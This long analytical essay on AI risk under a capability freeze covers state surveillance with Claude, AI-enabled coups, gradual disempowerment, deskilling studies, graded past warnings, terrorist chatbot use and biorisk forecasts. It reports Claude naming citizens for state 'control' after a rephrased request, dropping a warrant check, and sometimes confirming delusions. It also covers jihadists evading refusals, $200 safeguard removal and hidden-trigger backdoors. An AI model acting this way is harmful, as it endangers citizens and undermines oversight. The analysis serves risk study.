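| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Built surveillance software and analysed posts | 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition accounts |
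| Consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | Engineered a system to intercept phone traffic | About 25 million SIM cards |
| Contractor, probably for Chinese officials | Scored foreign news by political sensitivity | 15 to 30 or more articles a day |

The Chinese religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts and now has one office. In Mali, a single consultant did engineering that would normally take a team, and also had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Another Chinese operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to run a recruitment effort in the local dialect among Uyghurs in Syria.

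Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that these operators all used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Anthropic's most capable models, so the capability needed is well below that of the best models of 2026. Claude also refused inconsistently. It declined to produce one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, but the bans did not affect the system in Mali, which runs on other models on the intelligence service's own computers.

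Anthropic chose notable cases, and it could see what users asked Claude to do much better than what later happened to the people named. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. But a large enough fall in cost could eventually change whom they target. An office that can manage only fifty investigations a month will spend them on leaders, but if it could manage thousands, it could also investigate ordinary members of a congregation. The Chinese religious affairs unit's targets already ranged from cardinals to private citizens.

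### False alarms

Surveillance data is noisy, and dissidents are rare. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are organising protests, and a system flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system produces 4,500 correct names and about 500,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one suspect in a hundred is an organiser, and no police force could question all the suspects.

Cheap language models change this calculation because they can check every suspect a second time. If the second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 4,050 organisers and 5,000 innocent people would remain, so nearly half the people on the list would be organisers. In practice, the second check would often rely on the same posts and misclassify the same jokes, so the improvement would be smaller. These numbers are invented, and none of the published cases includes an error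 rate.

A regime may also care little whether its surveillance is accurate if people fear it. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reports that people sifted through photographs to produce the Chinese billboards showing jaywalkers' faces, though many observers credited facial recognition. It adds that the Chinese government routinely overstates what it can do. Fear of a system that doesn't work can still keep people at home, at least until enough of them notice that nothing happens to those who go out.

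### Winning an argument and changing a country

Surveillance finds people who already disagree with the government, and persuasion might reduce their number. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on current models, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

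The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. They tied only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from supplying a lot of information quickly, an ability any government could buy.

Changing opinion across a population is harder than changing it in an experiment, because people outside the experiment may not enter the conversation or pay attention. Suppose 2% of the population talks to a persuasive chatbot, the conversation changes the minds of 5% of them, and half of those changes last. The lasting shift across the population is 0.05 percentage points. Opponents can run persuasive chatbots too, and friends and rival news sources will draw people back toward their earlier views.

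Anthropic's records of influence operations are consistent with this. The operations had more trouble reaching an audience than producing good arguments. A French company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of what investigators identified drew little response. The operations that reached the most real people went through state media with an existing audience, such as a radio station in the Central African Republic.

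A dictatorship already has the means to reach its citizens, and it can block opponents' chatbots. If most citizens get their answers from a few state-controlled assistants, the 2% in the calculation above could become most of the population. China's censored models make this possible in principle. Nobody appears to have measured how these models affect political opinion over years, and the Hackenburg experiments tested debate between strangers rather than gradual exposure to a biased assistant.

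### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also use AI to take control of a government that isn't yet a dictatorship. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* that this could happen even in established democracies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects. *AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators are limited, as the Stasi was, by their reliance on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI that did their jobs would remove that limit.

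The report names three dangers. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that inspectors would struggle to find. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help in a coup.

Most of this needs better AI than exists today. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Present agents still make elementary mistakes over a few days of work, so a government staffed by them would soon stop functioning. Secret loyalties are closer in a limited form, since researchers have already hidden triggers in models that make them leak passwords. But a trigger of that kind is far simpler than the ability to recognise a good moment for a coup and quietly work towards it for months. Companies already restrict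 their strongest hacking models to selected users, but if AI capabilities were frozen, open-weight models would probably erode the advantage of exclusive access.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that targeted political disruption will take considerably fewer people once hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos Preview spreads to other developers and eventually to open models. This is plausible for steps such as cutting off a ministry's communications. But the plotters would still need troops to obey them and officials to keep obeying them afterward.

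Autonomous weapons might replace some of those troops. Anthropic found a small Russian team using Claude to write software for a drone swarm in which an onboard model could pick targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Such drones could kill demonstrators without a soldier's consent, but people would still have to build, charge and launch them. Drones also can't do the continuing work of a state, such as running a tax office or guarding a prison for years.

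### Longer-lasting or permanent

Dictatorships lasted a long time without AI. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for about seven decades, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. AI may therefore contribute little to the survival of a regime that uses it, and comparisons like the one in *AI-tocracy* are much better evidence of AI's effect than the Chinese government's survival is.

Insiders also overthrow dictators more often than protesters do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, while popular uprisings and public pressure for democracy together accounted for about a fifth.

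Suppose a dictatorship has a 4% chance of ending each year, so that it lasts 25 years on average, and that the causes divide in the same proportions as in Svolik's figures. If AI eliminated every threat from the public, the yearly chance would fall to 3.2% and the average would rise to about 31 years. If AI also halved the threat from insiders, the average would rise to a little over 50 years. An even chance of surviving a thousand years would require a yearly risk of about 0.07%. This is only a rough illustration, because Svolik's figures concern leaders, who often fall while their regimes continue. Still, making a dictatorship permanent would clearly require a far greater reduction in risk than prolonging it.

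Citizens also gain tools from AI. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes activists who built facial recognition to identify police officers who hid their names at protests. Portland, Oregon's ban on the technology in public spaces didn't cover one developer's private use. Open-weight models could help dissidents translate, publish and get round censorship. Activists still have less power than the police, who can arrest the people they identify rather than only embarrass them.

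On this evidence, existing AI probably prolongs some dictatorships, mainly by making local protest easier to suppress and surveillance cheaper to staff, but it doesn't appear able to make one permanent. That judgment is most likely to prove too optimistic if regimes use AI to watch their own officials, since insiders threaten a ruler more than the public does. There are early signs of this. The Iranian units in Anthropic's report vetted candidates for official positions, and the Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score its staff's articles and recommend whom to keep or fire. A ruler who could have every general's messages read each night would be much harder to plot against. But someone has to run that system, and if AI cuts its staff from thousands to a handful, the person in charge becomes the insider best placed to overthrow the ruler.

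## Gradual delegation: theory, usage data and studies of lost skill

Elected governments and companies, like dictators, depend on other people, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. If governments and companies handed more and more of people's work to AI, people could lose that influence without a coup, a war or a power-seeking AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

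### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also influence them simply by being needed. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present in every society.

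In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Shops sell the coffee people want because people spend some of their pay on it. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments need taxes, educated workers, and police and soldiers who follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

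Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so those that ruin a community tend to disappear with it. If AI systems produced and passed on much of a society's culture, harmful ideas could spread further before the damage they caused stopped them.

Trouble in one system can make the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A government could tax AI companies and pay the money to people without jobs, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

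The paper describes two possible outcomes. In one, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the other, they can't afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Nobody has to intend either outcome, since a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to a rival that doesn't.

### How much of this existing models could do

In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit says we should expect these systems to serve people less well "when human cognition ceases to be useful". Existing models are far from making it useless. They are still unreliable on long tasks, and they can't nurse a patient or mend a roof. But parts of the argument need much less:

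| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Companies stop training people for some jobs | A belief that AI will soon do them |
| People turn to AI for company, news and entertainment | Cheap, adequate AI |
| Staff approve AI decisions they rarely check | Cheap, adequate AI and pressure to work fast |
| Most people can no longer earn a living | AI and robots better than people at nearly all work |
| A government no longer needs taxpayers, police or officials | The same, under the government's control |
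| Nobody can understand the laws or markets | AI far better than people, with authority over both |

A company may prefer AI that is worse than its staff. Suppose an employee spends $50 worth of time on an insurance claim and gets 2% of claims wrong, while a model costs $1 per claim and gets 10% wrong. If each mistake costs the company $100, a claim costs $52 on average with the employee and $11 with the model. If each mistake costs $1,000, the employee is cheaper, at $70 against $101.

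With these invented numbers, the model is cheaper whenever a mistake costs less than about $610. Making the model free would raise that limit only to $625. Without better accuracy, falling prices would therefore do little to extend delegation to decisions where mistakes are expensive. But a company counts only the mistakes it pays for, so if customers bear the cost of wrongly refused claims, the company has a reason to use the model anyway, and its competitors have a reason to copy it.

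The later steps look out of reach. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse later, but before AI can do everything. Under a capability freeze, automation would stop once companies had handed over all the work that existing models can do. It would probably stop before wages collapsed, because so much work still needs physical labor or reliable judgment. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate how much work a given level of AI could replace, so this conclusion is a judgment.

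### What people hand over in conversations

Before AI competes with people on its own, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that this competition could already weaken human influence if the people using AI mostly pass on its suggestions. To see how often individuals do something like this, they had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025-level model.

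They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, and for users who left moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases of all three kinds were rare. Severe cases involving false beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion, were the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it so. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of false beliefs.

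About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of the far more common conversations about software.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings changed. Users also rated the risky conversations positively more often than average, so training models purely to please users could make the problem worse. However, a preference model that Anthropic uses in training neither clearly favoured nor discouraged such answers.

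These figures show that some people rely on chatbots in ways they regret, but the figures are weak evidence for gradual disempowerment. Letting Claude write a break-up message doesn't take away someone's job or vote. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they acknowledge that the process it describes is more permanent and widespread than what the study measured.

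Evidence about institutions would be more relevant, but it is scarce. Surveys such as the one of financial firms record how many firms use agents, but not what the agents are allowed to decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, but nobody appears to publish that figure.

### Whether people lose the skill to take over again

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Lost skill matters here mainly because it makes delegation harder to reverse.

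The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

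Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, that rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations nearly doubled, so the doctors may have been seeing different patients or working under more pressure. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as often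 happens when high starting rates are partly due to chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The study's own data give another reason for doubt. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Such systems usually improve detection in trials, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. But the same pattern could appear if the doctors had become less attentive, which is closer to how Budzyń and colleagues interpret it.

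A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
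|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't helped those doctors, so they may not have relied on it much.

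Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital that had to stop using AI might do worse at first and then recover.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only the Polish study. Both colonoscopy studies tested image-recognition software on a single visual task, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a manager or civil servant leaves judgment to a language model for years.

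### Would people let it happen?

People can take work back from AI if delegation goes badly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that whoever does so first would be at a competitive disadvantage. A bank that brings back human decision-makers has to pay them while its rivals don't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that allows it. A law that applied to every bank in a country would remove much of the disadvantage within that country.

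Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance that might slow or reverse them. People who see jobs disappearing may organise, vote differently or refuse to use the technology, and the conflict could begin well before AI is capable of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they think companies would use their growing profits to overcome it.

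Their own example of the tobacco industry partly supports both sides. The industry's lobbying and advertising influenced governments and public attitudes for decades, but didn't prevent the eventual fall in smoking in Britain. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely but doesn't show that it would succeed, and he describes his historical comparisons as mainly illustrative.

Owners and voters would also keep their legal rights. Shareholders could dismiss a manager who left everything to AI, and a parliament could ban AI from the courts. Kulveit and colleagues answer that legal control can become a formality if politicians rely on AI to propose laws, write them and explain what they mean. They also cite an argument that owning property doesn't guarantee power, because England's landed aristocracy lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But that was a period of rapid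 technological change, and a freeze would make it easier for existing owners and institutions to keep up.

Some critics think AI that reliably obeys its user would solve the problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares such an AI to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, rather than to being carried by someone else. Kulveit and colleagues don't think obedience is enough, because competition between companies could produce an economy that nobody wanted even if each company's AI followed its instructions perfectly.

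Another objection is that earlier automation eliminated many jobs without making people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate, whereas AI may eventually do both. This reply is good if AI keeps improving, but it is much less convincing for existing models, because companies and governments still need people for a great deal of work.

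### What a long plateau would change

A plateau in AI capability would give people time to discover which decisions they should not have delegated. Hospitals could run the randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues call for, and the results would still apply to the models in use years later. Limits on AI would also be easier to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly temporary, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. If models stopped improving, that incentive would grow much more slowly.

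If everyone believed the plateau would last, companies would also have less reason to stop training people for work that AI can't yet do well. But they could still stop training people for work that existing models do adequately, and the effect might not show for years. Suppose careers last 30 years, ages are evenly spread, and a profession stops teaching newcomers to work without AI. A third of those who learned to work without it would have retired after ten years, and all of them after 30. An experienced doctor may recover a skill within months of losing the software, but someone who never learned it would need training, and there might be nobody left to provide it.

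Organisations would rebuild their work around AI, closing offices and discarding procedures that depended on people. Regular work without AI would preserve some of the skill, but it costs money every year, and a company whose AI had worked well for a decade would be tempted to stop paying for it.

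## How earlier warnings about released models turned out

Some warnings about AI are already old enough to check, although it could take decades to find out whether people are handing too much of their work to machines. Checking a warning fairly means treating it as a forecast and establishing who made it, which models it was about, the date by which it was supposed to come true, and what would have proved it wrong.

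Many of these warnings predict that models will be able to help someone cause a catastrophe, not that anyone will use them to do so. A year without an attack counts against a prediction that one will happen, but it is little evidence about what models are able to do, which has to be tested.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld all but a small version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It gives no date or scale for any of them.

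Many language researchers were unimpressed by OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reports that some saw no reason for it except to attract media attention. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing up its claims.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, by which time it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched online forums where people discussed misusing GPT-2. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their interest faded within months. Governments and skilled criminals would have been much harder to observe. Withholding the model probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse,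 since students had already replicated it and one group had published a similar model.

All four misuses later became common, with far better models. The French company's use of Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with articles closely matches the first. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes a 2024 reflection by Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement. Clark thought that well-informed forecasts come true eventually, but that people have "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely.

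OpenAI later treated its nine-month delay in fully releasing GPT-2 in 2019 as too cautious. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. His objection has some merit, because the delay did little harm and nobody knew at the time how people would use such a model.

### Chatbots and pandemics

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues gave three small groups of students without scientific training an hour with chatbots such as GPT-4. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The paper concludes that chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible "as soon as they are credibly identified", but accepts that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a beginner.

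No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise didn't measure how much more AI helped than a search engine would have. The prediction also has no date, and it applies only once scientists have identified a pathogen likely to cause a pandemic. The paper says that only smallpox, of the four pathogens, was especially likely to cause one if released deliberately, and that beginners could not make it.

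Four months later, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to seek help from AI models in obtaining the 1918 influenza virus. The participants spent one to three hours using Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and a version without its safeguards. Nobody got a complete plan, though one person came close. Gopal and colleagues predicted that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

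Part of that prediction has held up well. Removing Llama 2's safeguards cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3–6 million to train such a model, and people have since stripped the safeguards from much better open models. The rest remains unproven. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which were far more capable than Llama 2, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners without it. But the paper sets no threshold for how capable a future model would have to be, so its defenders can always argue that a later model will prove it right.

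In July 2023, Dario Amodei, who had also helped write the GPT-2 announcement and now ran Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He said that extrapolating two to three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The period he described ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

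No such attack is known, but Amodei's forecast was about whether models could enable one. At the start of the forecast period, models in the laboratory trial often recommended the wrong materials, so they were not yet filling in every missing piece for beginners. By the end, models gave better advice, but no published laboratory trial shows what beginners could do with it. The forecast is also hard to disprove because it claimed only a "substantial risk", which is consistent with almost any outcome.

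His later writing is even harder to grade. Transformer quotes his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he fears that if enough malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". That may be true, but he gives no date by which to judge it.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports a newer warning, with a deadline of September 2027. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety expects a moment of alarm about biology like the one Mythos caused in cybersecurity. He says there could also be another disruption like the Hugging Face hack "or a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". These differ enormously in severity, so anyone grading the forecast later should count them separately.

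### The deepfake elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he said he couldn't prove it. A month later, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI.

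AI-made election fakes did appear, but later counts were low. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use that Wired collected from elections around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, but no evidence that they changed a result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

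These counts miss fakes that people shared in private messages, and Meta was judging its own platforms. Romania is a possible exception, because in December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election and mentioned AI in its ruling. But the evidence officials published mainly concerned coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared money. For 2024, the prediction looks mostly wrong, even though so many elections that year gave it plenty of chances to come true.

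### Automated cyberattacks

In January 2024 Britain's NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. When that period ended, there was little evidence that it had. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. According to CoinGeek, a Cambridge study of criminal forums found very little discussion of whether AI hacking tools were proving useful. Anthropic had reported in August 2025 that a criminal used Claude Code to extort 17 organisations, but the Cambridge study found no such pattern in the wider criminal underground.

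In campaigns that began in August 2026, attackers using AI agents breached hundreds of organisations within months. This was the clearest evidence for the NCSC's prediction, and it came about seven months after the prediction's deadline.

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment was reassuring on two points. It judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still have to be involved. The first judgment has narrowly held, because Google's November report did not describe an attack that was autonomous at every stage. The second looks too optimistic for ordinary break-ins, though not for advanced ones.

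Events did not confirm every cyber warning either. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it feared what attackers could do with a comparable model, but the attackers that autumn mostly used cheaper models and exploited well-known weaknesses.

| Forecast | Deadline | Precise enough to fail? | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 misuse, 2019 | None | No | Right kinds of harm, wrong model |
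| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | None | No | Cannot be graded |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | None | Only on removing safeguards | Right on safeguards, otherwise unproven |
| Amodei's testimony, 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly | Too early for 2025, unclear for 2026 |
| Election deepfakes | End of 2024 | Partly | Mostly wrong |
| NCSC, more and worse attacks | January 2026 | Partly | Right direction, apparently late |
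| NCSC, full automation unlikely | End of 2026 | Yes | Narrowly standing |

The cyber warnings have the best record, but they were also the easiest to test. Criminals attack computers many thousands of times a year, so an increase shows up quickly, while mass death from a pathogen may happen once in decades or never. The autumn attacks show only that automated hacking became common, since none of them came close to a catastrophe.

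### What terrorists have done with AI

The best evidence on organised terrorists' use of AI comes from a July 2026 study of Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. She interviewed 27 former members in north-east Nigeria and conducted 57 interviews in all. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that both main factions had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, improve explosives and review what had gone wrong.

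Foreign jihadists ran repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Both factions set up specialist units to ask the chatbots commanders' questions, and trained users learned to get around refusals and switch accounts. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told AFP the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new.

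The study changed a common view that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and using it mainly for propaganda. It also showed that a group with trainers and several accounts could get past safeguards with little trouble, at least with the models of those years. It doesn't show how much more dangerous AI made the group. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the report contains no forensic evidence or platform records and relies largely on defectors' accounts, many of them unverifiable. Juelich doesn't claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI stayed conventional.

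Reports link ChatGPT to three other attacks, but none shows that the attack depended on AI. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* cites the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which police called the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, and a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026. Indian investigators say a man accused over the November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*.

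CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Terrorist groups usually prefer proven methods because a failed experiment wastes money and exposes members, and guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. The Breaking Defense article is more pessimistic, arguing that knowledge and planning largely explain why the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing far fewer. If AI gave more attackers that knowledge and planning ability, many more people could die, though each attack would still be far smaller than a catastrophe.

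### Why a quiet record is hard to read

A warning can lead to precautions that prevent the harm. Anthropic's Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer, and if no attack follows, that precaution may be part of the reason. But anyone could run GPT-2 after November 2019 or an uncensored Llama 2 after July 2023 without any such precaution, so the lack of a disaster with those models is fairly good evidence that they weren't dangerous enough to cause one easily.

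The record of earlier warnings is much weaker evidence about later models. Gopal and colleagues were mainly warning about models more capable than those of 2023, and critics who cite GPT-2 as a false alarm are relying on a model that could barely produce factually consistent text. But a warning that always concerns the next model can never be proved wrong. If capabilities were frozen, there would be no next model, and people who issue such warnings would have to say whether existing models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

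People also remember past forecasts selectively. Critics of AI safety cite the GPT-2 story and the deepfake elections, while people worried about AI cite the cyberattacks. Few on either side recall the dull forecasts that were about right. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require a list of warnings and reassurances drawn up before anyone knew the results.

Sceptics reasonably argue that if experts warn of a danger that doesn't arrive, officials and the public may ignore them when a real one does. Clark, who still wants governments to monitor AI closely, calls it "a big problem" when people use imagined future risks to justify today's policies. He also warns that governments rarely give back powers they have gained.

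A few years without an AI-assisted catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were 2% a year, and the years were independent, there would be about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of seeing none in five years. Over 50 years, the same yearly risk would give about a 64% chance of at least one.

Five years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against the highest estimates of annual risk, since a 50% risk would produce such a record only about 3% of the time. The record can't be used to tell whether the annual risk is 2% or much lower, because a risk of 0.1% would produce the same result more than 99% of the time. It also provides little evidence about 2026-level models, which have been in use for less than a year.

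People who warn about rare disasters should say what early signs to expect if they are right, because the disasters themselves may not happen for decades. Failed plots, arrests and blocked requests are more common than successful attacks. Anthropic's review of nine months of misuse found five biological cases and no attack. If the company repeated the review every year with the same definitions, a steep rise in cases would support the warnings long before a catastrophe did, while a flat count would give sceptics better evidence than the mere absence of a catastrophe.

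## Surveys, forecasts and risk models: how much risk each route carries

Unlike most earlier warnings, several recent studies put numbers on the risk from AI, but almost none estimate the risk if AI stopped improving. A typical survey asks for the chance of a disaster by a certain year, and respondents expect models to keep improving until then.

Suppose somebody gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If f is the chance that models improve a lot, a is the chance of catastrophe if they do, and b is the chance if they don't, the answer combines all three:

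P = f × a + (1 − f) × b

With f at 50%, this person could believe that a is 10% and b is zero, in which case a freeze would remove all the danger, or that a and b are both 5%, in which case it would remove none. Only b is the risk under a freeze, and surveys rarely measure it. The best substitutes are forecasts that assume an ability models already have, surveys that include a scenario of slow progress, and risk models based on the test scores of existing AI.

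### The chance of an AI-assisted epidemic

The most useful forecast of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

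The institute then asked how that chance would change if AI gained various abilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the chance at 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the leading models were closed and resisted attempts to trick them, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA in major economies had to screen customers and orders. The study doesn't show how far these safeguards would reduce the 1.5% figure.

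It may already be too late to keep models like o3 closed, since open-weight models have passed o3 in general ability. Governments could still require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

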